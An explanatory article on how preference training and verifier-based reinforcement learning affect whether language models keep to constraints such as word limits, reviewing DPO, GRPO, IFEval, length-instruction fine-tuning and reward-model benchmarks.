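# How training on preferences and on checkable constraints shapes which instructions a language model sacrifices

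## Requests, constraints and the two kinds of training reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to answer prompts usefully. Many prompts combine a *request*, which is the task itself, with a *constraint*, which is a condition on the answer. In "Explain how vaccines work in at most 50 words", the request is to explain how vaccines work, and the constraint is the 50-word limit. When an answer cannot fully satisfy both, the model can drop detail to stay within the limit or exceed the limit to keep the detail.

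Which of these happens depends partly on how developers rewarded the model. In *preference training*, the reward reflects which of two answers a person or an AI judge chose as better. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a short program called a *verifier* checks the answer and returns pass or fail. Preference training tends to favour the fuller answer, while RLVR on constraints tends to favour the constraint. It is harder to say how far either tendency explains what a given model does.

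### When a request and a constraint collide

Many constraints don't make an answer worse. An explanation of vaccines that has to mention the word "antibody" can be as good as any other. Other constraints still allow a valid answer but lower its quality. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice and a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Someone could write that sentence, but it would probably not be the best summary of the text.

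Some prompts have no satisfactory answer, such as one that demands at least 100 words and at most 50. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes 444 impossible prompts, each with a proof that no text can meet every constraint, and none of the 15 models in the study passed all the checks on any of them. Because every answer to such a prompt must fail, researchers can learn only which constraint the model breaks, not how skilled it is.

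How much a constraint interferes with a request depends on the request. A 50-word limit doesn't hurt an answer naming the capital of France, but it forces an explanation of vaccines to leave out detail and makes it impossible to reproduce a 200-word poem in full.

### Preference training

Preference training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. That model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person or another language model marks the better one. From many such pairs developers fit a *reward model*, which assigns a number $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual link between these numbers and the judges' choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

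$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The predicted chance that a judge picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Each response has a 50% chance when the rewards are equal, and a response whose reward is 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

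The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus a *KL penalty*, which grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of its starting version. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the language model can collapse into giving a single high-reward answer.

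Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best possible model under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward through the model's own probabilities, so the pairs can train the language model directly. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Recent refinements such as *TLRS-DPO* (2026) still build on both the Bradley-Terry formula and the DPO loss.

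Preference training does not score constraints separately. Judges compare whole answers and give one verdict, so breaking a word limit lowers the reward only to the extent that it affects their choices.

### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced RLVR under that name. The method keeps the reinforcement learning step and its KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a pass and none for a fail. For a word limit, the function only has to count the words and compare the total with the limit. When the prompts contain such constraints, the method is called IF-RLVR, where IF stands for instruction following.

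When a prompt contains several constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the rewards for each. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checks length, format and keywords with code, uses a language model to judge matters such as style, and averages the two scores.

Much of this training uses GRPO, an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of answers, and the verifier gives each one a reward $R_i$. The algorithm then computes how far each answer stands above or below its own group:

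$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

If one of four answers passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is about +1.73 for the passing answer and about −0.58 for each failing one. Training makes the passing answer more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the verifier's reward on that prompt. GRPO can therefore only amplify compliant answers that the model already produces occasionally.

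Developers can adjust the KL penalty here too, and they set it very differently. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04. Pyatkin and colleagues set it to 0 when they trained base models (models without any earlier fine-tuning), so training did not penalize those models for moving away from their starting point.

### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard test of checkable constraints. It uses 25 types of constraint, including minimum and maximum word counts, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, output in JSON (a data format), all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. The 541 prompts began as ordinary requests with one to three of these constraints attached. The team used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked every prompt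 by hand.

IFEval reports accuracy per constraint and per prompt, and a prompt counts only if the answer meets all its constraints. In November 2023, GPT-4 met about 84% of constraints but satisfied only 77% of prompts. Those are *strict* scores, which check the answer exactly as the model wrote it. *Loose* scoring also accepts an answer that passes after removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. This prevents an opening such as "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure. But removing a line also changes the word count, so loose scoring can wrongly pass an answer that breaks a word limit. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

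Developers soon used IFEval's constraint types for training as well as testing. Tülu 3 attached them to ordinary requests and rewarded answers that satisfied them. A high IFEval score may now reflect practice on these 25 types. Pyatkin and colleagues report that models with as few as 2 billion parameters score above 80%, and they built a second test, IFBench, from 58 unfamiliar types.

Neither test's constraint score measures whether the answer is good. In one of IFEval's sample prompts, the model must use fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink, and three short lines pass. Some later users have added a minimum standard for quality. The evaluation in *Jais 2* (2026), a report on Arabic-centric models, gives zero to incoherent or heavily repetitive text however many constraints it meets, but a dull or thin answer that meets them all still gets full marks.

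### A worked example

The table below uses invented numbers to compare three answers to the prompt "explain how vaccines work in at most 50 words". The quality score runs from 0 to 10 and ignores the word limit. The last two columns show the quality score plus $w$ times the check, where $w$ is the weight developers put on the constraint.

| Answer | Words | Quality | Check | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 3 |
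|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full explanation | 120 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B: sound short explanation | 48 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| C: filler | 48 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If quality is the only reward, A scores highest. If the check is the only reward, B and C tie for the highest score, and GRPO would push the model towards both equally. With the sum, B scores $6 + w$ and A scores 8, so B scores higher only when $w$ exceeds 2. In general, breaking the constraint raises the total reward when it improves quality by more than the weight on the check.

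So no single weight is strict for every prompt. A weight of 1 is enough when meeting the constraint lowers the quality score by less than a point, but it fails on the vaccine prompt. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the quality score, so it matters how developers rescale several rewards before adding them.

A large weight can also cause harm. When $w$ exceeds 7, C outscores A, so filler under the limit earns more reward than a full explanation over it. B still outscores C at every weight, so the harm arises when the model rarely or never samples an answer like B.

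Preference training can include an implicit $w$. Judges who notice that A is 120 words long may mark it down, and if they mark it down by more than 2 points, the reward model will learn to rank B first. Finding out whether real reward models have learned this requires testing them.

The KL penalty can also keep the trained model favouring the response with the lower reward. Suppose the starting model writes A ten times as often as B, and $w$ is 3, so B's reward is one point higher. By the formula for the best penalised model, a $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^1$, about 2.7, and the trained model still writes A nearly four times as often. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the trained model writes B about 2,200 times as often as A.

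When the check is the only reward, B and C earn the same, so by the same formula the best penalised model keeps the starting model's ratio of B to C. If the starting model rarely wrote filler, the trained model rarely will either. Without the penalty, the objective does not favour B over C.

### Inability and priority

A model that answers the vaccine prompt in 53 words may simply be bad at counting words, so the overrun alone doesn't show that its training put explanation above brevity. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) asked models for passages of an exact length on any topic, so no particular request competed with the length constraint. GPT-4.1 still hit the target only 1.9% of the time, because it had no way to keep count. When the prompt made it print a countdown marker before each word, the figure rose to 94.2%.

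On real requests, the markers raised GPT-4.1's exact length matches from 9.7% to 74.9%, while the quality score from an *LLM judge* (a language model that rates answers) fell from 4.84 to 4.06. Much of that drop seems to have come from the markers rather than the length limit. When the model first wrote a free draft and then revised it with markers, it matched the length 66.9% of the time and quality rose to 5.33.

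A model that sacrificed brevity for content would mostly exceed the requested length. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. About half the answers complied. In one run, 31.5% were too short and 19.3% too long, which fits poor counting better than a preference for fuller answers. But poor counting cannot fully explain the errors, because compliance dropped by 30.5 points when the instruction read "Use no word count except N", which required the same counting.

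A maximum is much easier to obey than an exact length, since the model can stop early. On *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of length instructions, GPT-4o scored 49.1 for exact lengths and 97.0 for "at most" limits. Trouble with counting could explain why a model writes 53 words when the limit is 50, but it is a poor explanation for writing 120.

Peng and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each IFEval prompt from each of two models. The share of prompts with at least one fully compliant answer was over 20% higher than with a single sample, so the models could often produce a compliant answer that they did not usually give. Some of those successes may be luck, and passing the compliance check does not show that an answer was good.

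Researchers have also tried to sort failures by reading the model's written reasoning. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates cases where the reasoning misses an instruction, cases where it resolves a conflict wrongly, and cases where it reaches the right decision but the final answer doesn't carry it out. Such labels can at most suggest why a model failed. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, sorts failures into categories that include "deprioritized" and "capability limitation", and warns that these after-the-fact labels do not identify causes.

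Controlled comparisons are more convincing. One is to keep the word limit and vary the request. If the model overruns even when the request needs little content, it probably lacks the skill. If it overruns more as the limit would cut more content, priority is the likelier explanation, because the counting has not become harder. Two benchmarks go part of the way:

- *ConInstruct* (2025) measured compliance on conflict-free prompts before adding conflicts, and length constraints had the lowest scores even there.
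- *VCIFBench* (2026), a test on video, looked for constraints that fail together more often than their separate failure rates predict. Length limits became fragile alongside required content, although the pairings were not random.

Comparisons of a model before and after training are also harder to interpret because RLVR on word limits may teach the model to count, which would raise compliance without changing what the model is inclined to give up. Sampling the earlier model many times helps by showing whether it could already produce good compliant answers. Response quality has to be measured as well. Some loss is unavoidable when meeting the constraint lowers quality, as in the vaccine example, where moving from A to B loses two points. Moving from B to C loses five more without improving compliance, and better counting would not explain that loss.

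## Word limits after training on preferences

The prompts in preference data rarely state a word limit, so judges can seldom mark down an answer for breaking one. The preferred answers also tend to be longer, and models trained on them learn to write longer answers.

### From longer winners to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tracked the preference for length through each stage of training. They used three datasets of paired answers. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, answers to technical questions were ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, using one prompt that encouraged a helpful reply and another that encouraged an unhelpful one. The researchers fitted a reward model to each dataset, then used it in reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open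 model. The table gives answer lengths in tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

| Pairs | Longer answer wins | Correlation of length and reward | Answer length before and after | Reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The last column compares answers of similar length before and after training. On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored barely higher than before, so almost all the improvement in reward came from writing longer ones. The Stack model's answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so it had less to gain from making them longer.

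The pairs favored longer answers only mildly, and a larger imbalance didn't reliably lead to a stronger dependence on length. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance and the strongest dependence. The reward models seem to have amplified the imbalance. They gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores, which suggests that they learned little from those pairs. In most of the pairs they ranked correctly with confidence, the longer answer had won, and in most of their confident mistakes, they had scored the longer answer higher. Length is easier to detect than accuracy, so it made up much of what the reward models learned.

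Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone produced most of the usual gains. On WebGPT, the model trained this way beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers themselves.

Some of this preference for longer answers is reasonable. Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length influences judgments through the amount of information an answer contains. If the prompt doesn't specify a length, a judge may have good reason to choose the answer with more information.

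*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were still slightly longer on average in the human judgments it analysed. Reward models have changed more than the human preference data, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that attempts to remove their length bias often overcorrect.

### What pairs without limits leave open

A simplified reward shows why ordinary pairs can teach a preference for length but not respect for a limit. Suppose the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

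$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,\ell(y) - c\,v(x,y)$$

Here $q$ is how well the answer handles the request, $\ell$ is its length, and $v$ is 1 if it breaks a limit in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ is the reward for each extra word, and $c$ is the cost of breaking the limit. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = (q_1 - q_2) + b(\ell_1 - \ell_2) - c(v_1 - v_2)$$

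If the prompt contains no limit, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both zero, so the last term disappears. Every value of $c$ then fits the judges' choices equally well, but those choices still affect $b$.

Real reward models start from language models whose training data already included many instructions, so their effective $c$ need not be zero. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favor answers that obey length limits. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations with human rankings, in which the longer answer ranked higher in about 60% of the test pairs. They then gave each model pairs of adequate answers to prompts with a length limit, where only one answer in each pair obeyed the limit. The models picked that answer about half the time, no better than chance.

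The reward models' choices barely depended on the prompt. When Cai and colleagues replaced every prompt with the words "empty prompt", the models still made the same choice in at least 88% of pairs. A word limit in the prompt is therefore unlikely to affect their choices.

### A limit that a strong model has already met

Yuan and colleagues (2024) measured how often released models exceed a word limit in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. They took 802 prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and collected answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large without mentioning length. The length of the shortest answer became the limit for that prompt. Each limit was therefore achievable, but most models would exceed it if the prompt didn't mention length.

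They then began each prompt with an instruction to use that many words or fewer. They also checked answers to the original prompts against the same limits, which shows how much difference the instruction made.

| Model | Over the limit without the instruction | Over the limit with it | Average words without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1% | 49.3% | 277 → 187 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 39.0% | 282 → 180 |
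| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8% | 37.0% | 219 → 183 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 84.8% | 28.2% | 296 → 162 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7% | 17.6% | 223 → 158 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 84.2% | 10.2% | 302 → 154 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88.6% | 7.0% | 303 → 145 |

Every model wrote less when the prompt contained a word limit. The Llama 3 models cut their answers by about half and GPT-4 Turbo by about a third. Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large have low figures in the first column partly because the limits were often based on the lengths of their own answers.

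Some of the answers that broke the limit may have exceeded it by only a few words. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit most often when it was above 200 words, and the words in long answers are harder to count. The word-counting program also treated "I'd" as two words, so an answer that just met the limit by ordinary counting could fail.

Yuan and colleagues measured quality with a win rate. An answer over the limit lost automatically. Otherwise, an LLM judge that saw only the original request compared it with the answer that had set the limit. GPT-4 Turbo won 29.2% of these comparisons and Llama 3 8B Instruct won 22.5%. Since only compliant answers could win, dividing by the share of compliant answers estimates the win rate among them, which is about 58% for GPT-4 Turbo and 24% for Llama 3 8B. These estimates are rough because the two models complied on different prompts. But GPT-4 Turbo could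 clearly write good answers within a limit, even though it often exceeded it, while the much smaller Llama complied reliably but wrote weaker answers.

### How far preference training explains the violations

Developers trained GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 on preferences, yet the models' violation rates in this test ranged from 7% to 49%. Preference training alone therefore doesn't determine how well a model follows a length limit. One plausible reason for the gap is that some developers included many prompts with length limits in their training data. Yuan and colleagues point out that most developers don't publish this data, so the explanation is hard to check. They found few length instructions in the public sets.

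Base models, which have had no preference training, did even worse. Llama 2 70B exceeded 62.6% of the limits and Llama 3 8B exceeded 71.6%. Their answers averaged 582 and 1,935 words, respectively, and both models won fewer than 1% of comparisons. A base model continues text and often fails to stop where an answer should end, so its overruns are weak evidence about whether it would sacrifice a word limit for a fuller answer.

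The ranking was different on a second set of 240 prompts, from the benchmark MT-Bench. The base Llama 3 8B exceeded 27.9% of limits, compared with 44.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. But its lower violation rate means little, because its answers were so poor that they won only 2.3% of comparisons.

Comparing one model before and after training on ordinary pairs is more informative, and it suggests that such training can move compliance in either direction. Yuan and colleagues applied DPO with 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, after first fine-tuning the base models on the preferred answers. On the AlpacaEval prompts, violations rose slightly for the base Llama 2 70B, from 62.6% to 65.8%, and fell for the base Llama 3 8B, from 71.6% to 58.1%. They also fell for Llama 2 70B Chat, from 28.2% to 15.1%, but that model's answers to prompts without a limit had shrunk from 296 words to 218 on average, so it may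 have met more limits just by writing less.

*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) makes a much stronger claim. The study asked nine models to explain concepts in exactly 35 words, varied the length of the prompt, and found the worst compliance when prompts were about 27 words long. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common form of preference training, because it rewards helpfulness. Its evidence is an "RLHF ablation" that raised compliance by 598% on average.

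But Baxi deleted words such as "comprehensive" and "detailed" from the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request, and did not retrain any model. A model told to be comprehensive in 35 words has two competing instructions, so removing one should make the other easier to follow. The experiment shows an effect of the prompt, but it can't show how the models would have behaved without RLHF.

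The study's figures are also inconsistent. The text gives average compliance before the deletion as 6.54 out of 10, but the results for individual models range from 0.08 to 0.29 on a scale of 0 to 1. Only three of the nine models in those results appear in the study's list of models tested. The study also describes a 24-word answer as near-perfect, although its scoring rules give 4 or 5 out of 10 to an answer that far from 35 words.

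### Adding limits to existing pairs

Yuan and colleagues also developed a remedy, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), which adds limits to existing preference pairs without collecting new judgments. Take the vaccine request, and suppose a judge preferred the full 120-word explanation to the sound 48-word one. LIFT makes two new pairs from this choice:

- With a limit of 130 words, ten more than the longer answer, both answers comply and the 120-word answer still wins.
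- With a limit drawn at random between 48 and 120 words, say 80, the 120-word answer breaks the limit and the 48-word answer becomes the winner.

If the judge had preferred the shorter answer in the first place, it would win both new pairs.

Both pairs contain the same two answers, so a fixed preference for long or short answers can't explain both results. In the simplified reward, the pair with the 80-word limit requires $c$ to exceed the longer answer's combined lead in quality and length. LIFT always puts the limit first, however large that lead and however small the overrun.

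Yuan and colleagues dropped 223 of the 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs, whose answers were within ten words of each other in length, and made 5,954 new pairs from the rest. They report that the winner changed in 1,083 of these. That number doesn't fit their rule, which changes the winner whenever the longer answer had won. They count 1,894 such pairs, and 1,083 in which the shorter answer had won.

They trained models with DPO on the old and new pairs together and compared them with models trained on the old pairs alone. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary DPO, then for LIFT. The last column is the win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit.

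| Starting model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Base | 65.8% → 7.1% | 4.6% → 13.6% | 13% → 15% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% → 2.7% | 10.4% → 14.2% | 12% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 58.1% → 6.1% | 5.0% → 11.1% | 12% → 12% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% → 3.1% | 25.1% → 25.6% | 27% → 26% |

For the base models, violations fell by about 90%. Most of their gain in win rate came from fewer automatic losses, since the compliant answers were about as good as before. These results are stronger evidence about causes than the comparison of released models, because each row starts from one model and uses the same underlying answers. Both versions went through preference training, and the large difference came from adding pairs with limits.

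LIFT made answers shorter when the prompt set a limit, not in general. Without a limit, the LIFT version of the base Llama 2 70B averaged 220 words, slightly more than the 211 of the ordinary DPO version. With limits, it averaged 151. Yuan and colleagues also tried a form of DPO that penalises length in general, but that model still exceeded the limit 45% of the time. When they cut every limit to a tenth, ordinary DPO almost always exceeded them, while LIFT did so less than 10% of the time.

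The effect on ordinary prompts was small and mixed. Llama 3 8B Instruct won 22.7% of comparisons after LIFT, against 25.8% after ordinary DPO. After correction for answer length, the two rates were almost equal. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the raw win rates were almost equal, but the corrected rate dropped from 23.3% to 20.5%.

The tests were also fairly similar to the training. Both used the same sentence to state the limit and covered only maximum lengths. When LIFT changes the winner, nobody checks whether the new winner is a good short answer. It is the answer that the judge had rejected, and it may be short because it is poor.

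### Comparing prompts instead of answers

Cai and colleagues raise an objection close to this last weakness. They extended LIFT's data to include minimum lengths and trained reward models on it. The reward models quickly became better at identifying which answer obeyed a limit. Their accuracy on quality improved at first, then declined with further training.

Yuan and colleagues found no comparable decline in their models. They trained the models directly with DPO and stopped when the win rate on a validation set began to fall, which may have kept the models from reaching the later stage where quality suffers.

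Cai and colleagues' alternative is *response-conditioned* modelling. Ordinary preference training compares two answers to the same prompt. Their method keeps the answer the same and compares two prompts, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the roles exchanged:

$$P(x_1 \text{ beats } x_2 \mid y) = \frac{e^{r(x_1,y)}}{e^{r(x_1,y)} + e^{r(x_2,y)}}$$

They would add a limit to the prompt that the preferred 120-word explanation breaks, such as 80 words, and train the reward model to score the explanation higher without the limit than with it. For the rejected 48-word answer, they would instead add a limit that it meets, and train the model to score the answer higher with the limit than without it.

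Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the answer's quality and length cancel out. This isolates the effect of the limit, which ordinary pairs leave undetermined. The method never has to label a worse answer as better for the reward model.

Both broken and satisfied limits are needed in the comparisons because, with only broken limits, a reward model could fit the data by lowering its score whenever a prompt mentions a limit, regardless of the answer's length.

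The original pairs stay in the training data, so the reward model still learns which answers people prefer. The approach also works with DPO. Cai and colleagues report that their DPO version had the highest win rates for quality among the methods they compared, while giving shorter answers and following length instructions more closely. They suggest that the approach could extend to other kinds of instruction, but their experiments concern length.

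### Length compliance since 2024

*LIFEBench* tested 26 models released up to spring 2025. It combines 360 tasks with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words and three kinds of instruction: exactly, at most and at least. On "at most" limits, 19 models scored above 90 out of 100, but only o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60 on exact lengths.

The "at most" scores and the violation rates of 2024 measure different things, although the scores look far better. GPT-4o exceeded 39% of Yuan and colleagues' limits but scored 97.0 on *LIFEBench*. One reason is that *LIFEBench* gives partial credit. For exact lengths, an answer that is too long by a fraction $d$ scores $100 \times e^{-2d}$, so an answer 4% too long scores about 92. If the "at most" score falls at the same rate, a model could exceed 39% of its limits by 4% each and average 97.

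The limits also differ in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues set each limit below the length of most models' usual answer to that prompt. *LIFEBench* uses the same ten lengths for every task, and a maximum of 8,192 words hardly constrains an answer to an ordinary question. Its high scores still suggest that large overruns had become uncommon in strong models by 2025, but they don't show how often those models run slightly over a tight limit.

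Poor counting still accounts for part of the problem. When *LIFEBench* asked models to report the length of their own answers, they tended to exceed short targets but report fewer words than they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small Chinese model, reported the requested number even when its answer had a different length. Reasoning can help, because a model can draft an answer, count the words and revise it before replying. o3-mini scored 75.4 on exact lengths, the best result in the test. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, scored 47.7, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, scored 54.3.

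When asked for very long texts, models usually write too little, which a learned preference for long answers would not explain. Four base models asked for exactly 8,192 words wrote averages of between 567 and 1,090. Their fine-tuned versions did better, so the shortfall begins before preference training.

*LIFEBench* also looked at whether models kept to a length by writing worse text. Most did not resort to repetition or filler, and quality usually peaked at targets of 512 or 1,024 words. However, the LLM judge generally gave longer answers higher scores, despite instructions to ignore the length requirement. Lower scores at short targets could therefore reflect lost content, the judge's preference for length, or both.

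In 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested only requests for very short, exact lengths, so their figures don't show how often newer models would exceed maximum lengths like those Yuan and colleagues set.

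## How reward models score answers that break a constraint

Suppose a reward model scores a full 120-word answer and a plainer 48-word answer to "explain how vaccines work in at most 50 words". If the longer answer scores higher, training on that reward will teach a language model to ignore the limit. Three research groups have tested how reward models treat broken constraints. None built a test around pairs like this one, because it is debatable which answer should win when the one that breaks the constraint is also the better explanation.

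### One constraint at a time

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models in six areas. One area, Precise IF, has 160 prompts, mostly questions that people had put to chatbots. The team added to each prompt one constraint of a type used in Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench. For example, one prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. Each prompt comes with four answers, only one of which passes the verifier. A reward model gets the item right if it scores that answer highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

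Malik and colleagues point out that it is not clear in advance whether a poor answer that meets a prompt's constraint is better than an excellent one that misses it. So they tried to keep the answers similar in quality. They took all four answers to each prompt from the same model, dropped the harshest word-level constraints, including the rule that each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and checked every item by hand to make sure that compliance had not made the answer worse.

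The simplified reward from the previous section shows what is left to measure. A compliant answer $y_1$ beats a violating answer $y_2$ when

$$(q_1 - q_2) + b(\ell_1 - \ell_2) + c > 0$$

where $q$ is quality, $\ell$ is length, $b$ is the reward per extra word and $c$ is the cost of breaking the constraint. If the answers are equally good and equally long, any positive $c$ is enough. In the vaccine example, the full explanation leads by two quality points. A reward model with $c = 0.5$ and no preference about length would do well on Precise IF and still rank the full explanation first. Precise IF therefore measures whether a reward model notices a broken constraint. It reveals little about how much quality the reward model would give up for compliance.

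Scores are low even when quality is held constant. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, got 66.3% of the Precise IF items right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, got 61.9%, and the other 19 scored between 35.0% and 57.5%. The paper's introduction puts leading models below 40%, which doesn't match its results. The same Skywork model scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers. With 160 items, each Precise IF score has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so small gaps between models mean little.

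A larger reward model didn't do better on constraints. Malik and colleagues trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 Instruct as reward models on the same preference data. The 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion one on factual accuracy, by 81.3% to 74.3%, but scored 41.9% on Precise IF against 44.4%. This fits the earlier point about ordinary preference pairs. If they contain few constraints, a larger model trained on them gets no more information about how much to penalize breaking one.

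### Several constraints at once

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a 444-item test called IFBench, which is unrelated to Pyatkin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Its prompts weave several constraints into the request instead of adding one at the end. Some constraints concern length, format or keywords, and others concern content or style. GPT-4o wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team paired one that met every constraint with one that broke at least one, so guessing between the two would be right 50% of the time.

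The six dedicated reward models in the study did worse as the violations became fewer:

- When the worse answer broke three or more constraints (47 items), they chose correctly 72% to 87% of the time.
- With two broken constraints (133 items), the range was 62% to 69%.
- With one broken constraint (264 items), it was 54% to 60%, and the lowest of these scores are hard to tell from guessing.

The last group is the most relevant here because an overlong vaccine explanation breaks only one constraint. General language models acting as judges did not do much better on it, with o3-mini scoring 64.6% and GPT-4o 54.4%. When Peng and colleagues combined a reward model with code that checks the constraints, the score rose from 59.5% to 78.0%.

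In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that GPT-4o supplied the labels for that test and no person verified them. Their benchmark has 842 prompts with an average of 5.4 constraints each. More than half of the prompts include a system prompt or earlier conversation turns. For each prompt, one model wrote eight answers. When no script could check a constraint, two people independently judged whether each answer met it.

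The benchmark ranks one answer above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If one answer keeps the word limit but misses a keyword, and the other does the reverse, the benchmark does not rank them. Annotators then removed unclear pairs from those that remained, including pairs in which the lower-ranked answer was better in style or writing quality. This step removed about 29% of the pairs. It makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the cases in which a reward model would have to choose between an answer that meets more constraints and one that is better written.

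Wen and colleagues report Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, a model that scores $\tau$ has ordered a fraction $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs correctly. The best dedicated reward model scored 0.133, which corresponds to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, comparing whole answers two at a time, scored 0.513.

Human annotators reached 0.755, but they judged each constraint separately from a checklist. On that easier task, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.609. The checklist helped other models too, raising the open model GLM-4.6 from 0.270 to 0.422, so part of the difficulty is finding the constraints in the prompt. Even with the checklist, models were much better at confirming that an answer met a constraint than at detecting that it broke one.

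Several reward models appear in more than one of these tests.

| Reward model | Precise IF (guessing: 25%) | 444-item test, one constraint broken (guessing: 50%) | IF-RewardBench, tau (guessing: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% | – | 0.133 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 54.4% | – | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 41.9% | – | 0.124 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 41.9% | 53.8% | – |
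| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 40.3% | 56.1% | – |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | – | 58.7% | 0.040 |

The columns use different scales. By the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four answers, 41.9% on Precise IF corresponds to about 68% on pairs, and 66.3% to about 86%. The Skywork model at the top of the table drops from roughly 86% of pairs to 57% on IF-RewardBench. A likely reason is that Precise IF puts one checkable constraint at the end of the prompt, where it is easy to find, while IF-RewardBench mixes several, including constraints on style and situation that are harder to judge. Long conversations and system prompts don't explain the drop, because the model's tau was only 0.153 on single-turn prompts.

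These results make it likely that many reward models would rank the 120-word vaccine explanation first. If they often miss a violation when the answers are equally good, they should miss it more often when the violating answer is otherwise better. This is an inference, and it depends on how the reward model scores length.

### From rewarding length to penalising it

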